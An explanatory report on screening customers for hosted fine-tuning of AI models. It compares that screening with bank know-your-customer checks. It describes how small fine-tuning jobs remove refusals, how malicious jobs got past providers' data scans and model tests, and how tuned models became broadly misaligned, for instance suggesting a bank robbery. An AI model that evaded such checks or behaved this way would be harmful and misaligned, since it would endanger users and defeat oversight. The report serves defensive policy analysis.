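# Customer screening before granting access to fine-tune frontier AI models

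## What fine-tuning access and customer screening are

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. Several developers sell it as a service. A law firm, for example, can upload its own contracts and then use a version of the developer's model that drafts in the firm's style. Customer screening means checking who a buyer is, and what the buyer wants a product for, before or during the sale. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC) and do it under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. Screening is relevant to fine-tuning because a customer can also use the service to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

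### Safety training and fine-tuning

After the first and longest stage of its training, a large language model can continue almost any text, including text that would help someone write malware. In a later stage, called safety training, the developer teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and behave acceptably. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and the effects are not stored separately from everything else the model has learned. Further training changes the same weights, which is why *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), called customisation "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's guardrails.

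The most common method is supervised fine-tuning. The customer supplies example requests, each paired with the answer the model ought to give, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. To make a chatbot sarcastic, for example, a customer would pair plain questions about capitals and oceans with sarcastic replies. Google Cloud suggests using hundreds to thousands of examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten but advises starting with 50, on the grounds that ten won't noticeably change the answers. Ten may be too few to teach a skill, but Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents, led it to comply with most harmful requests. A variant, preference tuning, uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better.

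Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require example answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a loop in which the customer supplies prompts and a reward function, which is a rule for scoring answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, the reward function scores each one (between −1 and 1 in Google's service), and training shifts the model towards answers that scored well. A few dozen prompts can be enough. Abuse is probably harder for a provider to spot here than in supervised tuning, where the provider can at least read the answers the customer wants, because the customer's aim may be buried in a scoring program they wrote.

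Google and Microsoft keep costs down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B is, say, 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. The customer's job trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. The provider can store thousands of these additions alongside one shared model and delete any of them.

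That last power exists only in hosted fine-tuning, where training runs on the provider's computers and the customer doesn't need to hold the weights. Because the provider receives the training data, it can refuse a job. It can also test the tuned model before releasing it and switch it off later. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and do the same training on rented or private machines, without the developer knowing or being able to recall the result.

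The distinction is less clear in practice. *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, announced hosted tuning for models that are all open-weight, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. However strictly Amazon screened its customers, anyone it refused could download the same model. This is displacement, in which a refused customer gets the same thing from another source.

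### Who sells fine-tuning of which models

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed how eight developers protected their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered hosted fine-tuning. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their listed frontier (most capable) models, so nobody needed to ask for access. xAI and Alibaba kept the weights of their best models private but had released the weights of others.

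The table compares that survey with the providers' later listings. Google's listing comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, a running log with entries up to 23 November 2026. Anthropic's comes from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, because Anthropic sells tuning through Amazon's Bedrock service.

| Developer and seller | Tunable in November 2025 | Tunable at the latest listing | Date of listing | Developer's newest generation, November 2026 |
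|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.1 Flash Lite | November 2026 | Gemini 4 |
| OpenAI, direct | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini (existing customers only) | November 2026 | GPT-6 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | not surveyed | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini; GPT-5 with restricted access | May 2026 | GPT-6 |
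| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Amazon also sells tuning of its own Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite and Nova Pro. The OpenAI row will soon be empty because OpenAI is closing its self-serve tuning to everyone in January 2027. The row is already shorter. A user's list on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini.

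Of these models, Anthropic's lags furthest behind its developer's best. AWS opened Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, to customers for fine-tuning in July 2024 (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*, 2024), and it was still the Claude model on Amazon's list nearly two years later. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is two generations back, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is one. In May 2026, Microsoft described GPT-5's reinforcement tuning as "gated GA", a general release behind an access gate.

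Google is the exception. It no longer offers tuning of its most capable models, but it does offer tuning of one close behind them. Its newest tunable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out on 2 September 2026, and Google opened supervised tuning of it on 20 November. Google's first Gemini 4 model, the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, came out on 13 October, about six weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap in capability is wider than those dates suggest, because Flash models are the faster and cheaper line, and the log records no tuning for any Gemini 4 model. A year earlier, Google sold tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute listed as Google's frontier model.

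No developer in the table lists open tuning of its best model. Screening still matters now, because less capable models can also be dangerous. In September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash with extra training for cybersecurity, and restricted it to an allowlist, a register of approved customers. In November it opened tuning of the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash in a note that mentions no allowlist. Customers may not be able to rebuild the cyber version with a tuning job, since Google's own training presumably took far more data and skill, and Google can inspect what customers upload. Still, Google evidently thinks customers should be checked before they get one specialised form of this model.

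### The four layers of financial due diligence

The international standard for KYC comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. In the United States, the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, required regulators to write customer-identification rules for banks. Under those rules, a bank must generally collect at least a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them. Modern practice builds on these rules in four layers.

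1. **Identity check.** The bank confirms that the person or company exists and is the one applying. It may use documents or databases. For a company it also asks who owns and controls the business, because a company can be perfectly real and still be a front.
2. **Risk rating.** The bank sorts customers by the danger they pose, judging from such things as country, line of business and the product they want. A teacher opening a savings account rates low. A month-old trading company that wants to send large sums abroad rates high.
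3. **Enhanced due diligence.** For customers or products rated high, the bank inquires further. It asks where the money comes from and what the account is for, seeks evidence for the answers, and may require a senior manager to approve the account.
4. **Ongoing monitoring with reporting.** The bank compares what the customer does with what it expected. If the difference looks criminal, it files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, and it may not tell the customer that it has done so.

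The layers are ordered to save effort. Everyone goes through the first, which takes little work, and few reach the third, which takes much more. The fourth exists because the first three will miss some people. How much crime the system catches is disputed.

The best-known proposal to apply KYC to AI would screen the customers of compute providers, not those of fine-tuning services. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify large customers, keep records and report those that matched a high-risk profile. They point out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time but cannot recall an exported one. Similarly, a company can cut off access to hosted fine-tuning but cannot recall downloaded weights. However, their scheme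 would apply only above a threshold of total computation, set high to spare ordinary developers. A tuning job that costs 20 cents would fall far below it, so whoever sells the fine-tuning has to do the screening.

### Three questions a screen can ask

"Verifying customers" can mean checking who the customer is, whether the customer has a good reason for access, or what the customer is doing now. A provider that checks one of these learns little about the others.

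An identity check establishes only who the customer is. It deters people who fear being traced and lets a provider keep out someone it has already banned. It gives almost no information about intentions, since a malicious customer may apply under a real name. In a legitimacy check, the provider assesses whether the customer has a credible, lawful reason to want a risky product. Google's Fairwind Program, for instance, approves customers' defensive cybersecurity work before they may use the cyber versions of Gemini 4. However, people can invent reasons, and an honest newcomer may have little evidence to support theirs.

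The third kind, monitoring, examines what customers do. In November 2026 Google began to let companies that resell its models attach an anonymous label to each end user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person without knowing their name and does not have to act against the reseller's whole project. Monitoring works only after access has begun, which is a serious limit if the customer wants only one successful tuning job.

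Customer screening is different from permissions within a customer's own account, though the two can look alike. For example, Microsoft requires a user to have the "Foundry Owner" role before deploying a tuned model. This role controls which of the customer's employees can deploy the model, and is not a check on whether Microsoft should do business with the customer.

### How a screen goes wrong

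A false positive is an honest customer whom the provider refuses, flags or closes down. A false negative is a malicious customer who passes. Precision is the share of refused or flagged customers who really were malicious:

precision = malicious customers flagged ÷ all customers flagged

Suppose that 1,010 customers apply to fine-tune a model, and that 10 of them are malicious. The screen flags 8 of the malicious customers and 5% of the 1,000 honest ones, or 50 people. That makes 2 false negatives and 50 false positives, and the precision, or share of flagged customers who are malicious, is 8 ÷ 58, about 14%. If 10,000 honest customers apply alongside the same 10 malicious ones, the same screen flags 500 honest people, and precision falls to 8 ÷ 508, under 2%. When malicious customers are rarer, a larger share of the people flagged are honest, even though the screen still catches 80% of the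 malicious ones. Whether catching 8 malicious customers justifies wrongly flagging 500 honest ones depends on whether a flag leads to an extra form or a permanent ban, and on what those 8 would have done.

### The question and the main positions

Under tiered access, developers check who a customer is and what the customer wants the model for before allowing fine-tuning, and the checks grow stricter as the access grows riskier. Proponents draw an analogy with banking. They argue that checks are feasible because hosted fine-tuning passes through a few companies that can see the customer and withdraw the service, and that a provider can leave most customers alone if it reserves the hard questions for its riskiest products. Microsoft's Brad Smith had called for methods inspired by know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI before Egan and Heim wrote.

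Others would screen the fine-tuning job instead of the customer, by filtering the training data and testing the tuned model. This has the advantage of treating unknown customers and famous laboratories alike, but Stanford HAI found that training data could undo a model's guardrails even when moderation tools did not flag it. Its brief instead recommended that governments oversee downstream use, share information and reduce risks, and worry less about whether a model is open or closed. A developer can also decline to sell fine-tuning of its strongest models, which is roughly the current state of the market, but this denies the service to honest customers too.

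Sceptics argue that screening achieves little. They say a determined group will pass by setting up a plausible company, a refused one will download an open-weight model, and the checks will instead stop students, small firms and applicants from countries treated as high-risk. The disagreement is largely about facts: how completely fine-tuning removes safety training from current models, how often fake customers get through existing checks, and how much more a hosted model can do than the best downloadable one.

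## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety training

The argument for screening fine-tuning customers grew out of experiments in 2023. OpenAI had just begun to sell fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released Llama-2 for anyone to download and adapt. Both companies had put a lot of work into safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) tested how much of that training's effect would survive fine-tuning by a customer.

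### The 2023 experiments

The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, including malware and fraud. They gave each model the requests before and after fine-tuning it, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

Some of the tuning runs used between 10 and 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. Others used Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct, public datasets that developers train on to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly pair ordinary written instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct does the same with questions about images.

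| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
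| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives ahead of the user's request.

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from refusing almost all harmful requests to giving the most harmful kind of answer to nearly nine in ten. Ninety more examples raised that share by only three percentage points. None of the test requests had appeared in the training data, so the model had largely stopped refusing, rather than just memorising a few forbidden answers.

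Harmless data did less damage to safety, but it did some in every case the researchers tried. A company that tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca would have had a model that complied with almost a third of harmful requests, and might well not have noticed. Safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Training settings more aggressive than the official guidelines generally made the decline worse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reported that harmless tuning also degrades safety in models that process sound.

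These rates measure how often a model complied with harmful requests. GPT-4 judged only whether an answer broke the rules, so a score of 5 doesn't show that the malware would have run. The same rates would matter much more in a model capable of doing more harm.

Several of the same researchers argued in a Stanford HAI policy brief that selling fine-tuning makes a closed model almost as risky as an open one. That was a fair assessment in 2023, when OpenAI's check on training data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. The researchers also acknowledged that closed models might prove easier to protect later.

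### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security holes. The tuned model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. These answers included praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes (Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the training data matters as well as its content.

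Researchers at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a model tuned on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank.

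The researchers also made OpenAI's o3-mini misaligned through reinforcement training, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The training data itself held no bad answers for a provider to find. Misalignment also appeared when only part of the training data was bad. In a set of 6,000 examples, 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, although insecure code had to make up 75%. Few honest customers will have a dataset in which a quarter of the answers are wrong, but one who scraped advice from a poor source might.

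Later work found the effect in other models, though it varied greatly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reported misalignment rates between about 17% and 35% across four models and three datasets, and found that tuning on good data rarely caused misalignment. This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that harmless data weakened safety, because the two groups measured different things. A model can become more willing to answer harmful requests without volunteering harmful advice in response to innocent questions.

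The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the tuning had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before tuning and 60% after, the shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Control models tuned on the same prompts but with good answers showed almost no shift.

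The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, shifted least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen shifted little because they tuned with LoRA, whose small addition to the weights left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched, so its result may not be a sign of progress. Gemma-4-31B still shifted by 0.425 on deception. Assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons moved least of the eight behaviours, with no model averaging above 0.176. This is mildly reassuring about accidental changes, but it is little evidence about a customer who trains a model for that purpose, because the benchmark leaves out any behaviour that the training data directly targeted. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures.

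Others doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as the early papers suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Nadaf couldn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and the educational version, where the code is requested for a security course, in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version.

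Emergent misalignment is a weaker argument for customer screening than the loss of refusals. Someone who wants help with malware needs a model that has stopped refusing, and gains little from one that sometimes recommends robbing banks. A saboteur who wants to harm a model's users could benefit from emergent misalignment, but otherwise it is mostly a hazard for customers who meant well.

### Why safety training gives way

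Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but the ten-example fine-tuning run on Llama-2 undid much of it in five weight updates. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes to a model. Later research has developed that idea, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations.

One explanation for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. A model usually goes on to refuse if it opens with an apology and to help if it opens by agreeing. A customer's dataset in which every reply starts by doing what the user asked could plausibly shift those openings, even if it contained nothing objectionable. A second explanation is that refusal depends on a sparse set of weights, which ordinary training can disturb as a side effect. A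 third, called elasticity, is that the text from a model's first stage of training vastly outweighs its safety examples, so further training lets the model revert towards its earlier behaviour. The similarity between the customer's data and the developer's safety data also seems to affect how much safety training is lost. More than one of these explanations may be right.

After fine-tuning, a model still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that after harmless tuning, a simple linear rule could still use the model's internal activity to tell the two apart, even though the model refused less often. This suggests that tuning weakens the link between that distinction and the act of refusing. The finding fits Stanford HAI's view that tuning adds no new bad behaviour,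 but exposes behaviour the guardrails had suppressed. It also explains why a customer needs so few examples, since a model that learned to write malware from its original training text doesn't need to be taught how.

Emergent misalignment probably needs a different explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger in misaligned versions of GPT-4o, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many personas in its first stage of training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, along with their other habits. Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it during training cut misaligned answers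 from 27.7% to zero, but also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, so a provider could hardly use this method in a commercial fine-tuning service. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data, and never against each other.

### What a provider can do without knowing the customer

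Providers would have little need to screen customers if they could reliably catch dangerous fine-tuning jobs by technical means. They have four main defences.

Providers can check the training data before the job starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the scan finds too much, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. The four categories don't include malware or fraud. Such scans can catch blatant material if the scanner is good. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, but GPT-4, given the usage policy, flagged all 100. Scans do much worse when each example looks innocent on its own. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing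 Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight malicious tuning jobs based on earlier research, and basic moderation of the data caught none of them. Scanning also means the provider reads the customer's data, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

A provider can also test the tuned model before releasing it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in several categories, such as violence and sexual content involving minors, each with a pass mark. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds it if the rate of harmful answers is too high. Unlike data checks, these tests can catch damage from data that looked harmless, but they work best on a model that misbehaves openly. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to build eight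 malicious models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all eight got past the checks then in place.

The same researchers then measured how much a more thorough inspection would catch. They gave an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. The agent could question both models and run standard tests or design its own, and it ended each audit by scoring the job's risk from 0 to 10. It audited each of the eight malicious jobs and five honest ones 20 times. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of audits of honest jobs would trigger it. With all its tools, the agent caught the malicious job in 56.2% of audits (90 of 160), compared with 23.1% when it could only read the training data and 19.4% when it could only use a standard test of harmful requests compiled by Qi's team. Accepting false alarms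 in 5% of honest audits raised the rate with all tools only to 60.1%.

This is a large improvement on checks that caught none, but it would still let through more than four in ten malicious jobs. The false-positive rate is also based on only five honest jobs, some of which the researchers chose because they were hard to judge. Even if the 1% rate is right, among 10,000 honest jobs and 10 malicious ones, the agent would flag about 100 honest jobs and 5 or 6 malicious ones, so only about 5% of flagged jobs would be malicious. Better auditing seems possible. When a second agent reviewed ten audits of the same job, using only the training data and conversations with the models, it caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

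Some of the false alarms involved models that had become less safe, even though the customer would have been innocent. In one case, fine-tuning on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, produced a model that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

The third defence is to filter the model's answers as it produces them. Google Cloud's filters run separately from its Gemini models, so fine-tuning a model doesn't change them. Some are fixed, and block material such as child sexual abuse imagery and personal data. Customers set the thresholds of the others. The adjustable filters can therefore help an honest business protect itself from its own users, but they are a poor defence against a malicious customer. Egler and colleagues left the monitoring of tuned models during use for later work, so their 56.2% doesn't measure what a provider could catch with every defence running.

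Lastly, a provider can restrict what customers train and how. OpenAI let Qi's team choose only the number of training passes through their data. Selling only older or smaller models, as most developers now do, limits what a model can do once its refusals are gone, though it doesn't preserve them. A provider can also mix its own safety examples into every job. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after tuning was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. None of these runs left the model as safe as it had been before tuning. Domingues and colleagues report that the known remedies for emergent misalignment also reduce it without eliminating it, and that some only hide it until a particular context brings it out.

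All four defences depend on the provider running the model. Protections built into downloadable models have so far failed under continued training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found this in all 72 of its defended runs.

### Malicious customers and careless ones

The gap that these defences leave is the best technical argument for customer screening. If the best measured inspection misses over 40% of malicious jobs, a provider has reason to want fewer malicious customers. Identity checks also make each detection more useful, because they make it harder for a banned customer to return. Suppose each malicious job has an independent 56.2% chance of being caught. Someone who can open a new account after each failure has about a 68% chance of getting a model through within two attempts and 82% within three. If the provider knows who the customer is and bans them after the first detection, the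 chance stays at about 44%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since some kinds of job are much harder to detect than others, but bans would still lower the chance of success.

The experiments show that customers can remove a model's refusals, but not how much harm screening prevents. That depends partly on how many customers try and what they would gain over a model that anyone can download.

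Screening customers does not prevent them from removing a model's safety training by accident. A school-software company that fine-tunes a model on its own lessons will pass an identity check and can show the provider a legitimate use. Stanford HAI gives a nearly identical example, an educational app whose developer doesn't realise that fine-tuning has removed the safety measures. Accidents are presumably far more common than attacks, because most customers are honest. Accidents also did less damage to safety training than attacks in the 2023 experiments, but the people exposed may be children, and neither they nor the company will have any reason to expect a problem.

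Information and testing would help such a company. Stanford HAI recommended that providers warn customers that the original guardrails may not survive, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its safety checks. If a test finds damage, more training may repair it. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. However, when Rao and colleagues repeatedly damaged and repaired models, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared after they controlled for answer length. A customer who tries this remedy should test the model again afterwards, on more than the questions that revealed the fault.

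## Bank due diligence: what it costs and what it catches

Banks screen customers on a scale that no AI developer approaches. Banks and other businesses file millions of reports a year under the main US law, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The banks' mixed record is probably the best evidence on how a large screening system performs. Investigators use the reports heavily, but the authorities recover only a tiny share of criminal money, and nobody has a good measure of how much crime the system prevents.

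### From an alert to the police

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, again on Tuesday and again on Thursday. US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and splitting up deposits to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The bank's rule-based monitoring software raises an alert, and an analyst compares the deposits with the café's usual takings. If a street festival that week explains the deposits, the analyst closes the alert. If they make no sense for a café, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that keeps these reports in a database. Police may follow up the report at once, find it years later while investigating something else, or never open it.

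In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, ran a survey called *Getting to Effectiveness* to count what happens at each step. Nineteen banks with assets of roughly $50 billion or more supplied figures for 2017.

| Step | Number in 2017 | Per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the banks reviewed | about 16 million | 1,000 |
| Suspicious activity reports they filed | over 640,000 | 40 |
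| Reports that police followed up, if the median rate of 4% held at every bank | about 25,600 | 1.6 |

Analysts therefore dismissed about 96% of what the software flagged, assuming one alert per report, and police then asked about roughly 4% of the reports. The last row is the least reliable, because only some of the banks recorded police inquiries, and 4% is the median among those that did. It also leaves out any officer who read a report in FinCEN's database and never contacted the bank, so it understates how much police use the reports, and a bank lobby has little reason to correct for that.

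Europe's figures look a little better. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. EU countries received almost a million reports in 2014, around two-thirds of them in Britain and the Netherlands. Countries differ in what banks must report and what counts as an investigation, so the gap between 4% and 10% may mean very little.

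The American survey also covered about 2.36 million customers whom the banks had rated high-risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report that year, and police followed up on 0.3%. A tiered scheme for fine-tuning would probably have a similar top tier, in which nearly everyone who answers the extra questions has done nothing to arouse suspicion. These figures don't prove that the rating is useless, since judging it would require the same percentages for ordinary customers. A rating can also correctly flag a risky product, such as large transfers abroad, even if most of the people who buy it pose little risk.

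Matching names against lists is even less productive. The same banks employed over 915 people and spent about $173 million to check payments and customers against US sanctions lists. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million. Some banks found no true customer matches at all.

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million cash reports. It is unknown how many of the suspicious activity reports produced results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) that the United States had no comprehensive data on the outcomes of its money-laundering investigations. It recommended that the Justice Department work out how to collect that data. The department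 assigned the work to a drug-crime task force but closed the task force in 2025, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

### Leads and records

Police can use a bank's report to start a case or to help with one they already have. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched bank reports in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025 (IRS, 2026). Almost 89% of their investigations had at least one report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with a report.

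Critics and defenders of the system each cite the figures that support their view. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, treats the 11.7% as a sign of failure and describes 2025 as the fourth year of decline in the reports' value. But a report can still help a case that began with a tip, for example by confirming a suspect's address or revealing a second bank account.

The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. Two-thirds of the people under investigation had a cash report, but so do many honest people who run restaurants or sell used cars, and tax investigators take a particular interest in cash businesses. Without a comparison group of similar people who weren't under investigation, we can't tell how much the reports contributed. The 98% conviction rate in cases with a bank report has the same problem, since federal prosecutors win most of their cases. By FinCEN's count, the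 share of active FBI investigations linked to bank reports ranged from 15.1% for international terrorism to 47.6% for organised drug crime.

Investigators say the reports are useful. In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used them between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new suspects or widen a case. GAO designed the survey to represent the agencies as a whole, with a margin of error of three percentage points. In FinCEN's own 2025 user survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN says the low response may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO found that between 2% and 10% of those asked had replied in earlier years.

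Cash reports are the extreme case of records that almost nobody reads. Businesses filed roughly 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90%. The IRS objects to a higher limit because nearly half of the investigations it opened in 2025 involved a suspect with a cash report under $20,000. Most cash reports are presumably for small sums, so we would expect this even if small reports were no more informative than large ones. Still, investigators would lose the small reports if the limit rose.

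Fine-tuning providers could copy banks' record-keeping without copying their reporting. If a provider recorded who trained which model and on what data, investigators could search those records after an attack, even if the provider's screening had never stopped anyone. The records would also be more informative than a bank's, which show transfers of money but not the reasons for them.

### How much criminal money the authorities take

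Three estimates dominate the argument over whether AML rules work. Each is the money authorities seized divided by a guess at how much criminals made or laundered.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime published the best-known estimate of how much laundered money authorities catch in its 2011 report, *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*. Its researchers pooled earlier studies of criminal earnings and concluded that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of world output, with a plausible range of 2.1% to 4%. Using patchy national records of seizures, they estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of this, probably around 0.2%, or about $3 billion a year. Later accounts tend to give a higher share. *FinCEN Files underscore urgency of AML reform*, a bank association's opinion piece in American Banker, cites the UN office for the volume of laundering and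 then says the system catches "as little as 1%" of it.

Europol's figure is higher and is based on better records. For *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol collected data for 2010 to 2014 from the national offices that trace criminal assets. It compared these data with an academic estimate that the main illegal markets in the EU, such as drugs and counterfeit goods, earned about €110 billion a year. Authorities froze or seized 2.2% of that, around €2.4 billion, and courts finally confiscated 1.1%. Several countries supplied incomplete data.

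The harshest assessment is Ronald Pol's *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020). Pol compares about $3 billion in annual recoveries with roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, a recovery rate of 0.1%. Using industry surveys, he puts worldwide compliance costs at around $300 billion, so businesses spend about $100 for every dollar the authorities recover.

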